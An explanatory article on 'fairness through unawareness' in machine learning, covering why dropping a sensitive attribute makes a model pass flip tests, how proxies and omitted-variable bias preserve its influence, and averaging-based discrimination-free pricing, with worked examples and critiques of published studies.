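# Fairness through unawareness: what dropping a sensitive attribute does, and why the resulting model can pass counterfactual fairness tests

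## What does it mean to leave a sensitive attribute out of a model?

Fairness through unawareness is the rule that a predictive model is fair if it does not explicitly use a sensitive attribute, a characteristic such as race, sex or age on which decisions should not unfairly depend. It is the simplest rule in machine learning fairness, the study of how models that help decide on loans, premiums, jobs or bail should treat people. It is much criticised because the remaining columns can contain a good deal of the information in the deleted one. If a model never receives an applicant's sex, its prediction stays the same when a tester changes the sex in the record, so it passes that test whatever its other inputs contribute.

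Most of this work concerns tabular models, which take a table with one row per person and one column per fact. Verma and Rubin (2018), in *Fairness Definitions Explained*, follow one row of the German Credit data, which lists 20 attributes for each of 1,000 loan applicants. The applicant, whom they call Alice, wants to borrow 1,567 Deutschmarks for twelve months to buy a television. She has less than 200 marks in checking and less than 100 in savings, owns a house and a car, and has worked in her present skilled job for four years. She is 22 and, according to the file, a married woman. The bank recorded her as a good credit risk.

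In the usual notation, Alice's sex is the sensitive attribute $A$, the rest of her row is the feature vector $X$, and the recorded credit result is the outcome $Y$. The model's prediction of $Y$ is $\hat{Y}$. Many models first compute a probability, then apply a cut-off to turn it into a yes or no. Verma and Rubin's model gave Alice an 88% chance of being a good risk.

### The definition and its origin

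*Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) formally defines an algorithm as fair through unawareness so long as it does not explicitly use the sensitive attribute $A$ to make decisions. Any mapping $\hat{Y}: X \to Y$ that excludes $A$ satisfies this definition, which restricts the model's inputs but not what the model does with them. A model that approves everybody therefore qualifies, and so does one that guesses each applicant's sex from their shopping history and rejects everyone it classifies as a woman.

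Critics were discussing that second kind of rule before the definition had its present name. In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) include "fairness through blindness" in an appendix that catalogues discriminatory practices. They argue that deleting the fields for sex and for "interested in men/women" from a Facebook profile would almost surely not hide a user's homosexuality, because months or years of online activity encode it too. They cite an informal study that used the sexual preferences of a man's male friends to predict whether he was interested in men. They based their own proposal on "awareness", an explicit measure of how similar two people are for the task at hand.

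The phrase "fairness through unawareness" looks like a play on that title. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, use it for a naïve approach that fails because of "redundant encodings", ways of predicting the attribute from other features. Kusner and colleagues remark that the idea began as a baseline and later gained some support in its own right, and *On Formalizing Fairness in Prediction with Machine Learning* (2017) notes that a number of published predictors already met the definition. The wording has changed little since, and Bian and You (2025), in *Fairness Research For Machine Learning Should Integrate Societal Considerations*, still define it as excluding all protected attributes from the decision-making process.

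Almost everyone who introduces unawareness also points out its flaw, but it remains in use mostly because it is easy to apply and check. It requires deleting only one column, and anyone can verify it by reading the list of inputs, whereas rival definitions need a similarity measure, a causal model, or everyone's sensitive attribute. *Fairness in Machine Learning with Tractable Models* (2019) calls it the simplest definition of fairness and extremely simple to guarantee, and uses it as the comparison for a more elaborate method. This is a sensible comparison because a new technique is unnecessary if it does no better than deleting a column.

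### Definitions that look at the predictions

Unawareness concerns what goes into a model. The other common definitions concern what comes out, and four of them recur throughout the literature. The examples below come from a logistic regression that Verma and Rubin trained with the sex information included, and they compare married and divorced applicants only. (The column behind "men" and "women" has a coding error, described further down, so the figures illustrate the arithmetic and little else.)

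**Demographic parity** requires equal rates of favourable predictions across groups:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=0) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=1)$$

The model predicted good credit for 81% of the men and 75% of the women, so it fails.

**Equal opportunity** requires equal true positive rates, which means that it looks only at people whose outcome was in fact good:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=0, Y=1) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=1, Y=1)$$

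Among applicants with good credit the model got 86% right for both sexes, so it passes.

**Equalized odds** requires equal false positive rates as well:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=0, Y=y) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=1, Y=y), \quad y \in \{0,1\}$$

Among applicants with bad credit the model wrongly cleared 70% of the men and 55% of the women, so it fails.

**Individual fairness**, the proposal of Dwork and colleagues, requires similar predictions for similar people:

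$$D(M(x), M(x')) \le d(x, x')$$

Here $M(x)$ is the distribution over outcomes that the model assigns to person $x$, $D$ measures the distance between two such distributions, and $d$ is the task-specific distance between the two people. Verma and Rubin tried setting $d$ to the age gap divided by 56, the widest gap in the data. The predicted probabilities for two otherwise identical applicants five years apart may then differ by at most 0.09. Every pair five years apart met that limit, but 6.7% of pairs twenty-five years apart exceeded the corresponding limit.

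Hardt and colleagues proposed equal opportunity and equalized odds because they thought demographic parity was seriously flawed. If repayment rates differ between groups, demographic parity rules out even a perfect predictor ($\hat{Y}=Y$), which equalized odds always allows. Demographic parity also lets a bank approve qualified applicants from one group and unqualified ones from the other, as long as it approves the same percentage of each group.

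All three group measures condition on $A$, so calculating them requires the sensitive attribute of every person in the test data, even if the model does not use it.

### Dropping, averaging and pruning

The usual way to obtain an unaware model is to delete the column for $A$ before training. A regression then estimates $\mu(x) = E[Y \mid X=x]$, the average outcome among people with features $x$. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing*, rewrite this quantity in terms of $\mu(x,a)$, the average outcome for people with features $x$ and attribute $a$:

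$$\mu(x) = \sum_a \mu(x,a)\, P(A=a \mid X=x)$$

The last factor is a guess at the person's attribute from her other features. Fitting introduces it, without any programmer writing it in, because weighting the groups this way gives the smallest error possible with $X$ alone.

An analyst can instead keep $A$ during training, estimate $\mu(x,a)$ directly, and then average the predictions over the values of $A$ with fixed weights:

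$$h(x) = \sum_a \mu(x,a)\, P^*(a)$$

Actuaries call this the discrimination-free premium. According to *Discrimination-Free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (Zhang, Liu and Shi, 2025), the weights $P^*(a)$ are typically each group's share of the whole population, though an insurer may choose another distribution that it can justify socially. Either way, the weights must not vary with $x$.

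Dropping and averaging give different models. For a binary attribute the gap between them factors neatly:

$$\mu(x) - h(x) = \big[\mu(x,1) - \mu(x,0)\big] \cdot \big[P(A=1 \mid X=x) - P^*(1)\big]$$

The first bracket is zero when the average outcome does not depend on the attribute once $X is known. (Zhang and colleagues state a slightly stronger condition, that $Y$ and $A$ are independent given $X$.) The second is zero when people with features $x$ have the same group mix as the reference population. Otherwise the two predictions differ.

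An example with invented numbers shows how far apart the two models' predictions can be. Suppose that, among applicants with Alice's features, 90% of women and 70% of men repay, and that women make up 80% of the applicants with those features but only 30% of all applicants. The model trained without the sex column gives Alice a predicted chance of repayment of $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.7 = 0.86$. The model that averages the rates for women and men, weighted by their shares of all applicants, gives her $0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.7 = 0.76$. A bank with a cut-off of 0.80 would lend to her under the first model and reject her under the second, though neither takes her sex as an input when scoring her.

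Papers do not always make clear which of these models they mean. Robertson, Hollmann and colleagues (2025), in *FairPFN*, include a baseline labelled "Unaware" that trains on $A$ and then takes the plain mean of the predictions for its actual and alternative values. With the numbers above, that would give Alice 0.80. They acknowledge that the standard approach is to drop the column, and explain that they preferred theirs because it removed more of the attribute's causal effect. The choice is defensible, but a reader who skims the results could easily attribute this baseline's score to dropping the column. Insurance papers tend to distinguish the models more clearly. For example, *Discrimination-insensitive pricing* (2026) calculates both the unaware and the discrimination-free premium and plots them as separate curves.

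Averaging also shows that the definition is ambiguous. Since $h(x)$ depends on $x$ alone, it is a mapping from $X$ that excludes $A$, so it satisfies the formal condition of Kusner and colleagues. But Verma and Rubin read the same definition as a ban on using gender-related features in training, which $h(x)$ violates.

A stricter approach also drops every feature that correlates with $A$. Lindholm and colleagues describe the ideal case, in which $X$ splits into a part $U$ that is independent of $A$ and a part $V$ that is not, and the model is fit on $U$ only. The resulting model satisfies demographic parity by construction but loses all the information in $V$.

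Strict pruning can discard a lot of predictive information. In an example from Lindholm and colleagues, an insurer has two covariates, $X_1$ and $X_2$, whose correlations with the protected attribute are 0.1 and 0.9. The expected claim equals $X_1$, and the protected attribute adds no further information about it. Pruning discards both covariates because both are correlated with the attribute, so every customer pays the same premium. A second insurer, whose customers happen to show no correlation between $X_1$ and the attribute, could keep using $X_1$. Lindholm and colleagues think it unreasonable for the permitted covariates to depend on who is in the portfolio. This objection is strong in insurance, where premiums are supposed to track expected cost. It won't persuade someone who wants equal average premiums across groups, since pruning achieves that.

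### Columns that are easy to miss

So far $A$ has sat in one column with an obvious name. Real tables are messier.

Many models need numerical inputs, so analysts turn each categorical attribute into a set of yes/no columns, a step called one-hot encoding. Verma and Rubin's 20 attributes became 48 features this way. The attribute for personal status and gender produced four of them: single male (with a coefficient of 0.16), married male (−0.04), married or divorced female (−0.08) and divorced male (−0.14). Deleting only the column with "female" in its name would remove no information, because every applicant falls into exactly one category, so a row with zeros in all three male columns belongs to a woman. The right procedure is to remove every feature that came from the attribute, as Verma and Rubin did for their unaware model.

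Features derived from a sensitive attribute can also stay in the table after a script deletes the attribute itself. An analyst may have computed income relative to the average for the applicant's sex, kept a form of address such as "Mr" or "Ms", or added a score from an older model that took sex as an input. Deleting the "sex" column afterwards does not remove these columns.

Composite columns are worse, because no clean deletion exists. The original German Credit documentation at the UCI Machine Learning Repository, a public archive of datasets, lists an attribute called "Personal status and sex". *SAFES* (2024) reproduces its five codes:

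- A91: male, divorced or separated
- A92: female, divorced, separated or married
- A93: male, single
- A94: male, married or widowed
- A95: female, single

When a single column records both sex and marital status, deleting it to remove sex also removes marital status. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021) instead splits the column into one for marital status and one for sex.

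The split by sex is not valid for this dataset. The UCI Machine Learning Repository published a corrected version, *South German Credit* (2019), whose documentation reports severe errors in the old coding information. Single men and non-single women share code 2, so nobody can recover sex from the column. Alice's label, "married female", is the old reading of that code, and Alice may well have been a single man. The 81% and 75% quoted earlier therefore compare groups of codes, not men and women. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) records that many studies of group fairness continued to extract sex from the column years after the correction appeared.

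An analyst who doesn't want a model of these data to use sex can still delete the sex column, but has no way to check whether the deletion made men's and women's results any more equal.

### What "unaware" can refer to

People use "unaware" for at least three arrangements, which differ in who holds $A$ and when.

A model is fully unaware if $A$ is absent from its training data, its inputs, and any fairness constraint used to train it. An auditor who keeps the $A$ column in a separate file can still calculate every group measure defined above.

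Attribute-blind prediction is a looser condition. The model doesn't take $A$ as an input when it scores a new person, but its training may have used $A$. The averaged model $h(x)$ is one example. Another is a model trained under a fairness constraint, with $A$ excluded from the features and used only to measure the gap between groups. Theory papers often call this the "unaware setting", which can lead readers to confuse these models with ones whose training never used $A$.

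Zhang and colleagues describe a version in which the insurer never holds the attribute. The insurer sends transformed features and claims to a trusted third party, which has the customers' sensitive attributes, or copies with noise added for privacy. The third party fits one function per group, averages them with the fixed weights, and returns the premiums. The insurer can truthfully say that it has no record of anyone's ethnicity, although ethnicity shaped the fitted functions.

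Sometimes nobody has $A$, even for auditing. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes deliberate omission from data that are missing or legally unavailable. It cites US creditors, who must ensure fairness without collecting an applicant's race or religion, and Meta, where only 14% of teenage users share complete profiles. Whoever deliberately left $A$ out of a model can put it back for a test, but when the data do not exist, no one can compute demographic parity, equal opportunity or equalized odds directly. An auditor can estimate these measures by inferring $A$ from other information, but errors in the inference can make the bias look larger or smaller than it is.

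There is a partial way around this if people would supply the attribute as long as it stayed private. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (Kilbertus, 2021) develops protocols based on secure multi-party computation, a cryptographic technique that lets several parties calculate a joint result without showing one another their inputs. Users provide their sensitive attribute in encrypted form, and the protocols can then train a model under a fairness constraint or let an outside body check an existing one, without revealing the users' attributes to the company or the company's model to the outside body.

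## Why does an unaware model pass a flip test?

A flip test changes only the sensitive attribute in a record and checks whether the prediction changes. It works even when nobody knows people's real attributes, because the tester can enter each possible value in turn, and it needs no recorded outcomes. For a model that makes yes-or-no decisions, the procedure is short:

1. Copy each applicant's record.
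2. In the copy, change the sensitive attribute $A$ and leave the other features $X$ as they are.
3. Run the model on both records.
4. Count the applicants whose two decisions differ, and divide by the number of applicants.

The result is the flip rate. If $f(x,a)$ is the decision for a person with features $x$ and attribute $a$, and $a'$ is the switched value, then for $n$ applicants

$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i,a_i)\neq f(x_i,a_i')\big]$$

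where the bracketed term counts 1 if the decisions differ and 0 if they agree. When the attribute has more than two values, testers usually count a record if any of the alternatives changes the decision.

### A proof that ignores the data

Suppose that a model is deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same output, and that $A$ is not one of its inputs. Its decisions are then some function $g$ of the other features alone:

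$$f(x,a) = g(x) \quad \text{for every } a$$

$$f(x,a') = g(x) = f(x,a)$$

The two decisions agree for every record, so the flip rate is exactly zero. (If a model adds random noise when it scores people, the tester has to fix the random seed first.)

The proof does not depend on the training data, the model's accuracy, or how well $X$ predicts $A$. It therefore applies to every attribute-blind prediction, including the averaged model $h(x)$, which used $A$ in training. It also applies to the model that rejects anyone whose shopping history suggests they are a woman, because switching the sex field does not change the shopping history.

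A pass therefore confirms that the attribute is not one of the model's inputs. It doesn't show how many women get loans or how often the model's predictions about them are wrong.

### Causal discrimination in software testing

Much of the test's history is in software engineering. Galhotra, Brun and Meliou (2017), in *Fairness Testing*, define a program as free of "causal discrimination" if it gives the same output for any two people who differ only in the chosen characteristics. They wanted a stricter standard than equal approval rates. A program can approve two races at the same rate while picking one race's applicants at random and the other's by their savings, a difference that flipping race would expose.

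Their tool, Themis, draws records uniformly at random from a description of valid inputs. For each record it tries other values of the chosen characteristics until one changes the output, then moves on to the next record. It stops once the margin of error is small enough:

$$z^*\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{r}}$$

Here $p$ is the share of records that have flipped so far, $r$ is the number of records tried, and $z^*$ depends on the desired confidence level. The tool only compares two outputs, so it doesn't need data on what the right decision would be.

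Galhotra and colleagues ran Themis on 20 trained systems, 12 of which used methods designed to avoid discrimination. One was a decision tree that predicted from US census data whether a person earns more than $50,000, with a constraint against gender discrimination. Changing gender altered 11.27% of its predictions, but changes in opposite directions almost cancelled out, so its rates of positive predictions for men and women differed by only 0.52 percentage points.

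Conversely, an unaware model can have no flips and a large gap between groups. Galhotra and colleagues prove that the gap can never exceed the causal discrimination score, but their theorem counts every possible input equally, so that each combination of features appears equally often with each value of $A$, which isn't true of real populations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a program lends to anyone whose savings exceed some threshold, and that 60% of older applicants and 30% of younger ones qualify. Flipping age changes no decisions, but the approval rates differ by 30 percentage points. In Themis's random records, savings would be unrelated to age, so the gap would vanish.

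Galhotra and colleagues warn that a loan program that considers only income and savings can still favour older people. They also cite Amazon's choice of neighbourhoods for free same-day delivery, which did not explicitly consider race but correlated with it. They call discrimination measured on a restricted population "apparent discrimination". The word "apparent" is unfortunate, because actual customers experience this gap.

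Later tools look for failing records more efficiently. *Fairway* (2020) describes one called Aequitas, which samples at random and then makes small changes to each failing record to find others. *Adaptive Fairness Improvement Based on Causality Analysis* (2022) calls a record whose prediction flips an "individual discriminatory instance" and defines the causal discrimination score as the share of such records.

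The condition is still standard in this field, where it is often called "individual fairness". In *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks*, Ma, Xuan and colleagues (2026) modify neural networks until they can prove that changing the sensitive attribute doesn't alter the decision for any record in a given set. An unaware network would satisfy the basic version of their condition without any repair.

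### Verma and Rubin's two models

Verma and Rubin applied the test to the German Credit dataset. Switching gender changed their aware logistic regression's decisions for 8.8% of the married and divorced applicants. When they retrained the model without any feature derived from the gender column and repeated the test, no decisions changed.

They concluded that no other feature was acting as a proxy for gender, reasoning that a proxy would have produced flips like those of the first model. This is a mistake, because their test left every other feature unchanged, so any proxy had the same value in both copies of the record and could not cause a flip. One section later, they build a causal graph that assumes employment length is a proxy for gender, and the retrained model still included employment length as a feature.

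Because of the coding error in the gender column, the 8.8% measures the effect of switching codes, some of which mix men and women. These switches also appear to change the predicted probability very little. A logistic regression adds up weighted features to get the log-odds of a good outcome, then converts the total to a probability. With Verma and Rubin's listed coefficients, moving someone between the female category and the married or divorced male category changes the log-odds by 0.04 or 0.06, which shifts the probability by at most 1.5 percentage points. If those were the switches they made, everyone whose decision flipped was within 1.5 percentage points of the cut-off.

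A flip rate depends on how many people score near the cut-off as well as on how much weight the model puts on the attribute. *Toward Individual Fairness Without Centralized Data* (2026) reports both the flip rate and the average change in the model's raw scores, which captures shifts too small to alter a decision. For an unaware model, changing only the sensitive attribute leaves both measures at zero.

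### How the flip condition came to be called counterfactual fairness

Counterfactual fairness, as Kusner and colleagues defined it, requires that a model's prediction for a person would have been the same if their sensitive attribute had been different and everything it causes had changed too. A flip test changes only the attribute and leaves its effects as they were. People began to confuse the two in the year the definition appeared, when Galhotra and colleagues described counterfactual fairness as a comparison between populations that differ only in the sensitive attribute.

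In *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (2018), Garg, Perot and colleagues studied models that detect toxic comments. One model rated "Some people are gay" 98% likely to be toxic and "Some people are straight" only 2%. Their test swaps identity words and measures how much the score changes. They call the property "counterfactual token fairness" and acknowledge that it is more limited than counterfactual fairness in general. But they also define counterfactual fairness relative to whatever altered copies the tester generates, so a model that passes a one-word swap test can also be called counterfactually fair.

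One of the remedies Garg and colleagues propose, "blindness", replaces every identity word with the same placeholder, much as an analyst deletes a column from a table. They point out that this guarantees the model will pass the flip test, but that it may still discriminate through other words associated with the group. Blindness also cannot handle pairs such as "Christians go to church" and "Jews go to temple", where more than one word has to change.

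Introductory definitions of counterfactual fairness tend to leave out the causal part. *Fairness*, a module in Google's machine learning course, defines it as making the same prediction for two examples that are identical except for a sensitive attribute. The module illustrates this with two college applicants from different groups with identical qualifications, and recommends the rule when demographic data exist for only a few applicants. It also warns that checking such pairs gives a less complete view of bias than group measures. Google's developer glossary has much the same definition. *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025) credits the idea to Kusner and colleagues but describes it as holding all non-protected attributes constant.

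By the definition in Google's course, then, a developer can delete one column and correctly report that the model is counterfactually fair.

### Zero flips and remaining gaps

*CAFP* (Arévalo and Oliva, 2026) gives the causal definition, then openly substitutes $f(x,a) = f(x,a')$ as a "simplified and operational version" for models whose inner workings and causal background are unknown. Its method queries an aware model once for each value of $A$ and takes the plain mean of the two scores, as Robertson and colleagues did for their "Unaware" baseline. The mean is the same whichever value of $A$ is entered for a person, so its flip rate is zero by construction.

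Arévalo and Oliva also state that the method achieves perfect demographic parity "under mild assumptions", namely that the two groups are of equal size and that $X$ is independent of $A$. Their proof needs only the second. If the features are independent of the attribute, any function of those features has the same distribution in both groups, so deleting the attribute column would achieve parity too. This assumption is not mild, because it rules out proxies, and Arévalo and Oliva acknowledge that it fails in all three of their datasets.

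Their experiments show what happens when it fails. The table gives the percentage-point gap between groups in the rate of positive predictions, before and after averaging. COMPAS is a dataset of US defendants, and XGBoost combines many small decision trees.

| Dataset and attribute | Logistic regression | Random forest | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income, sex | 18.7 → 11.6 | 19.3 → 18.4 | 18.5 → 16.5 |
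| COMPAS reoffending, race | 23.6 → 16.3 | 18.3 → 13.4 | 18.2 → 14.1 |
| German Credit, age | 10.7 → 5.1 | 6.0 → 4.3 | 7.0 → 4.1 |

All nine gaps shrank but none reached zero, even though every averaged model would pass a flip test on every record. Accuracy barely changed. For logistic regression on the Adult data, it fell from 84.6% to 84.3%.

The largest improvement on the Adult data is doubtful, however. Arévalo and Oliva also report a gap of 17.8 points when the logistic regression scores everyone as the opposite sex. In an ordinary logistic regression without interaction terms, switching sex moves everybody's score in the same direction, and the average lies between the two scores. If the cut-off is the same throughout, the averaged model's gap must therefore lie between 17.8 and 18.7 points, but the published figure is 11.6. Either the set-up differed between the runs or one of the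 numbers is wrong. If the true figure is near 18, averaging barely reduced that model's gap.

Their bound on equalized odds has a more serious problem. According to their theorem, the averaged model's gap in error rates is at most half the average change in the original model's score when $A$ flips, in the outcome group where that change is larger. For an unaware model that change is zero, so every unaware model would satisfy equalized odds. The model that rejects everyone it predicts is a woman is a counterexample. The proof wrongly replaces a difference between two groups of people with a difference between two scores for the same person.

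Arévalo and Oliva present this bound as a certificate that practitioners can compute and compare with a regulatory threshold. But any company could obtain a perfect certificate by removing the sensitive attribute from its model's inputs.

### Flipping race in recidivism forecasts

Joshi (2025), in *Detecting Statistically Significant Fairness Violations in Recidivism Forecasting Algorithms*, trained four models on data from the US National Institute of Justice to predict whether people would reoffend. The paper gives the sample size as 250,000, but its flip tables add up to 25,750 people (10,949 white and 14,801 Black). The models are aware because their inputs included race.

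The logistic regression hardly used race. Flipping race changed the prediction for 28 white people and 41 Black people, about 0.3% of each group. Yet the model predicted "no reoffending" 2.3 percentage points more often for white people. Among people who did not reoffend, it wrongly predicted reoffending 4.2 points more often for Black people. With so few flips, most of each gap must have come from the other features.

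When Joshi relabelled white people as Black in another of the models, a linear discriminant analysis, 265 predictions changed from reoffending to not reoffending and none changed the other way. Relabelling Black people as white changed 354 predictions to reoffending and none to not reoffending. The direct effect of race therefore favoured Black people, but the overall rate of favourable predictions was 4.9 percentage points higher for white people. Someone who ran only the flip test would be wrong about which group got favourable predictions more often.

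Joshi uses McNemar's test, which checks whether flips go equally often in both directions but doesn't measure how many there are. The random forest had 681 flips, more than the linear discriminant analysis, but passed because the numbers in each direction were nearly equal.

Joshi then tried matching, which pairs each person with the most similar person of the other race and compares their predictions, rather than editing a single record. Two real people can also differ in other features, so even an unaware model can fail this test. Unlike the flip test, matching led Joshi to conclude that all four models treated Black people worse than their closest white counterparts.

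The evidence for that verdict is weak. Under the logistic regression, 3,175 Black people received a better prediction than their white match and 2,727 received a worse one, which contradicts the verdict. The matches also seem poor, since about 41% of the logistic regression's pairs received different predictions and random pairing with the same overall rates would give about 39%. The group gaps are much better evidence that the models' predictions favoured white people.

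### What a flip test can find

The flip test is useful for an aware model because it identifies the people for whom the attribute alone changes the decision. It requires only querying the model, so an outside auditor can run it without seeing the code. Group averages would not have revealed how heavily the census decision tree relied on gender.

Some critics object that the edited records are unrealistic. *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (2026) notes that flipping race while keeping the zip code can produce a combination that rarely or never occurs in the population. *TabChange* (2026) warns that leaving related attributes unadjusted can undermine the validity of fairness testing, and *Fairness Invariants* (2026) requires "husband" to become "wife" when sex changes. These are good objections if the edited record is meant to represent the same person with a different sex or race. They matter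 less if the goal is to find a programming mistake, since an implausible record can reveal that the code still uses the attribute just as well as a plausible one.

That makes the flip test a reasonable check on a model that is supposed to be unaware. Random noise aside, any change in the output means that the model still receives the attribute or something computed from it. The tester should flip the attribute in the raw record, before the software prepares the features. The flip then also changes any income figure computed relative to the average for the applicant's sex, and any yes/no column such as "married male" that an incomplete deletion left behind. But if the table stores "Ms" in a separate field, the original and flipped records both keep it, and the test won't detect the model's use of it.

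## How do the remaining features carry the removed attribute?

Deleting the column for $A$ leaves some of its influence in the model when two conditions hold. First, the other features must contain information about $A$, which Hardt and colleagues called redundant encoding. Second, $A$ must help predict the recorded outcome $Y$ even when the other features are known. Training then shifts part of $A$'s effect onto the features that correlate with it, which economists call omitted-variable bias.

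### Redundant encoding

Sometimes a single column reveals the removed attribute. If a table records family relationships, anyone listed as a husband is almost certainly a man. *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) mentions the name on a CV as another such feature, and browsing history as a case where a combination of features reveals the attribute.

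Features that each weakly predict the removed attribute can together predict it accurately. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of women and 40% of men visit a certain website. Guessing someone's sex from that one fact succeeds 60% of the time. With 21 such websites, and visits that are independent within each sex, guessing "woman" for anyone who visited more than half of them and "man" for everyone else succeeds about 83% of the time. With 101 websites the figure is about 98%, although each website alone still gives only 60%. Two features can even determine the attribute together when neither predicts it alone. For example, if the attribute $A$ equals 1 exactly when two fair coin tosses differ, knowing one toss doesn't help in guessing $A$, but knowing both reveals it completely.

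Deleting every proxy for a removed attribute is hard. In *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, Yang and Dobbie (2020) considered doing this for the algorithms that predict which defendants courts can safely release before trial. They concluded it was unlikely to work in practice because nearly all the inputs correlate with race.

### Omitted-variable bias

A linear model with one feature shows how the attribute's effect moves. Suppose that

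$$Y = bX + gA + \text{noise}$$

where the noise is uncorrelated with $X$ and $A$. A regression that receives both inputs recovers $b$ and $g$. A regression that receives only $X$ estimates the slope $\text{Cov}(X,Y)/\text{Var}(X)$, and substituting the equation for $Y$ gives

$$\frac{\text{Cov}(X,\; bX+gA+\text{noise})}{\text{Var}(X)} = b + g\,\frac{\text{Cov}(X,A)}{\text{Var}(X)}$$

The added term is the omitted-variable bias. It is zero if $A$ has no effect of its own ($g=0$) or if $X$ and $A$ are uncorrelated. The bias is an error in causal research because it distorts the estimated effect of $X$, but it helps prediction because the changed slope minimises squared error when $A$ is missing. *Eliminating Latent Discrimination* (2018) points out that it is also how seemingly neutral features come to act as proxies.

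Features differ in how much of their slope comes from the added term. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *Discrimination-free insurance pricing*, contrast native language with diabetes. A language spoken only by members of one ethnic group may have almost no direct bearing on insurance claims. In that case $b$ is near zero, and nearly all of the feature's slope comes from its association with ethnicity. Diabetes predicts health costs directly but is also more common in some ethnic groups, so its slope includes both $b$ and the added term.

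### A worked example with biased labels

Suppose that an employer trains a model on supervisors' ratings. Let $A$ be a fair coin, with 1 for men and 0 for women. Measured output is $X = A + U$, where $U$ has mean 0 and variance 1 and is independent of $A$, so men's output is one point higher on average. The supervisors rate output accurately but then give every man an extra point:

$$Y = X + A + \text{noise}$$

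The aware regression has a coefficient of 1 on output and 1 on sex. Its average prediction is two points higher for men, one point because of output and one because of the supervisors' bias.

Without the sex column, the coefficient on output becomes $1 + 0.25/1.25 = 1.2$, because $\text{Cov}(X,A) = \text{Var}(A) = 0.25$ and $\text{Var}(X) = 0.25 + 1 = 1.25$. The gap between men and women falls from 2 to 1.2. Dropping the column therefore removes most of the supervisors' bonus, but 0.2 points of it remain through the higher coefficient on output.

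The surviving fraction follows a simple rule. The difference in average $X$ between the groups, $\Delta$, equals $\text{Cov}(X,A)/\text{Var}(A)$ when $A$ is binary. Multiplying it by the new slope gives

$$\text{gap without } A = b\,\Delta + g\,\rho^2$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between $X$ and $A$. Here $\rho^2 = 0.2$, so a fifth of the bonus survives. With several features, $\rho^2$ becomes the $R^2$ of a linear regression that predicts $A$ from all of them. If they predict $A$ perfectly, deleting it changes nothing. Redundant encoding thus determines how much of the attribute's effect omitted-variable bias can preserve.

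The rule multiplies label bias by proxy strength, so neither does harm in this respect if the other is zero. Ceccon and colleagues found something similar in experiments on seven datasets. They removed members of the disadvantaged group from the training data, changed some of that group's favourable labels to unfavourable ones, and varied how well the features predicted group membership. They left the test data unaltered. They found that under-representation mattered less than researchers usually assume, and concluded that proxies combined with biased labels could matter far more.

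When $g$ is negative, dropping $A$ widens the gap. Reid and O'Callaghan's *Ignorance isn't bliss* uses a simulated hiring dataset in which men have more experience. The aware model offset this by giving a negative weight to being male. Without the sex column, women's share of the selected applicants fell from 27% to 17%. Experience alone predicted sex with a weighted accuracy of only 66%, so it could replace little of the lost correction.

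### Averaging the attribute out

The averaged model $h(x)$ described earlier avoids this shift because its regression includes $A$ when estimating the coefficient on $X$. In the example, averaging $X + A$ over equal shares of men and women gives $X + 0.5$. The coefficient on output is 1, and the entire gap of 1 is due to output.

| Model | Coefficient on $X$ | Gap between groups | Change when $A$ is switched | Extra squared error |
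|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aware | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Drop $A$ | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Average over $A$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Drop $A$ and $X$ | none | 0 | 0 | 2.00 |

The last column shows average squared error beyond the unpredictable noise. Every model except the aware one has a flip rate of zero, so a flip test cannot detect the 0.2 points of bias that remain after dropping $A$.

Averaging is slightly less accurate than dropping when measured against the biased ratings, because it does not use output as a proxy for who received the bonus. If the ratings should have reflected output alone, the averaged model is off only by a constant half point, while the unaware model exaggerates every difference in output by 20%.

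With a single feature, the two models rank everyone in the same order, so an employer who promotes the top tenth would choose the same people with either. Their scores differ, though, which matters when pay or premiums are set from the score. Adding a second feature that is unrelated to sex also makes the rankings differ, because the model trained without sex gives output too much weight relative to that feature.

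Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, proposed this kind of remedy and illustrated it with data from a US system that profiles unemployed workers. They reported that it eliminated proxy effects and predicted better than a model without the contentious variables. Lindholm and colleagues developed the remedy for insurance and describe Pope and Sydnor's procedure as essentially the same as theirs. Lindholm and colleagues also added, among other things, a probabilistic justification and corrections for cases where the averaged premiums don't cover the portfolio's costs.

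One illustration uses invented claims data in which 85% of smokers but only 30% of non-smokers are women, and women claim more often than men whether they smoke or not. Without the sex column, the expected number of claims is 0.229 for a smoker and 0.176 for a non-smoker. Averaging over sex instead gives 0.200 and 0.184. Dropping sex therefore makes smoking appear to add more than three times as many claims as it does, because the smoking column also reflects much of the difference between women and men.

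The averaged premiums in this example would cover 110.77 claims, but the portfolio produced 112. The insurer can close that gap by giving women a weight of 48.3% in the average, instead of their actual share of 44.8%. Averaging is least reliable for the strongest proxies, because some combinations of feature and sex never occur. If a feature records attendance at a girls' college, there are no men who attended from whom to estimate $\mu(x,a)$. The insurer can get around this by giving women all the weight in the average. But if the feature also records attendance at a boys' college, no choice of weights works, and the insurer has to drop the feature or extrapolate.

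It also requires data on $A$. *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2022) reduces this requirement with a neural network that takes only $X$ as input and produces one price for each value of $A$, which can then be averaged. The network also predicts $A$ for customers whose records lack it. On synthetic data with many missing values, it greatly outperformed a network trained only on the complete records.

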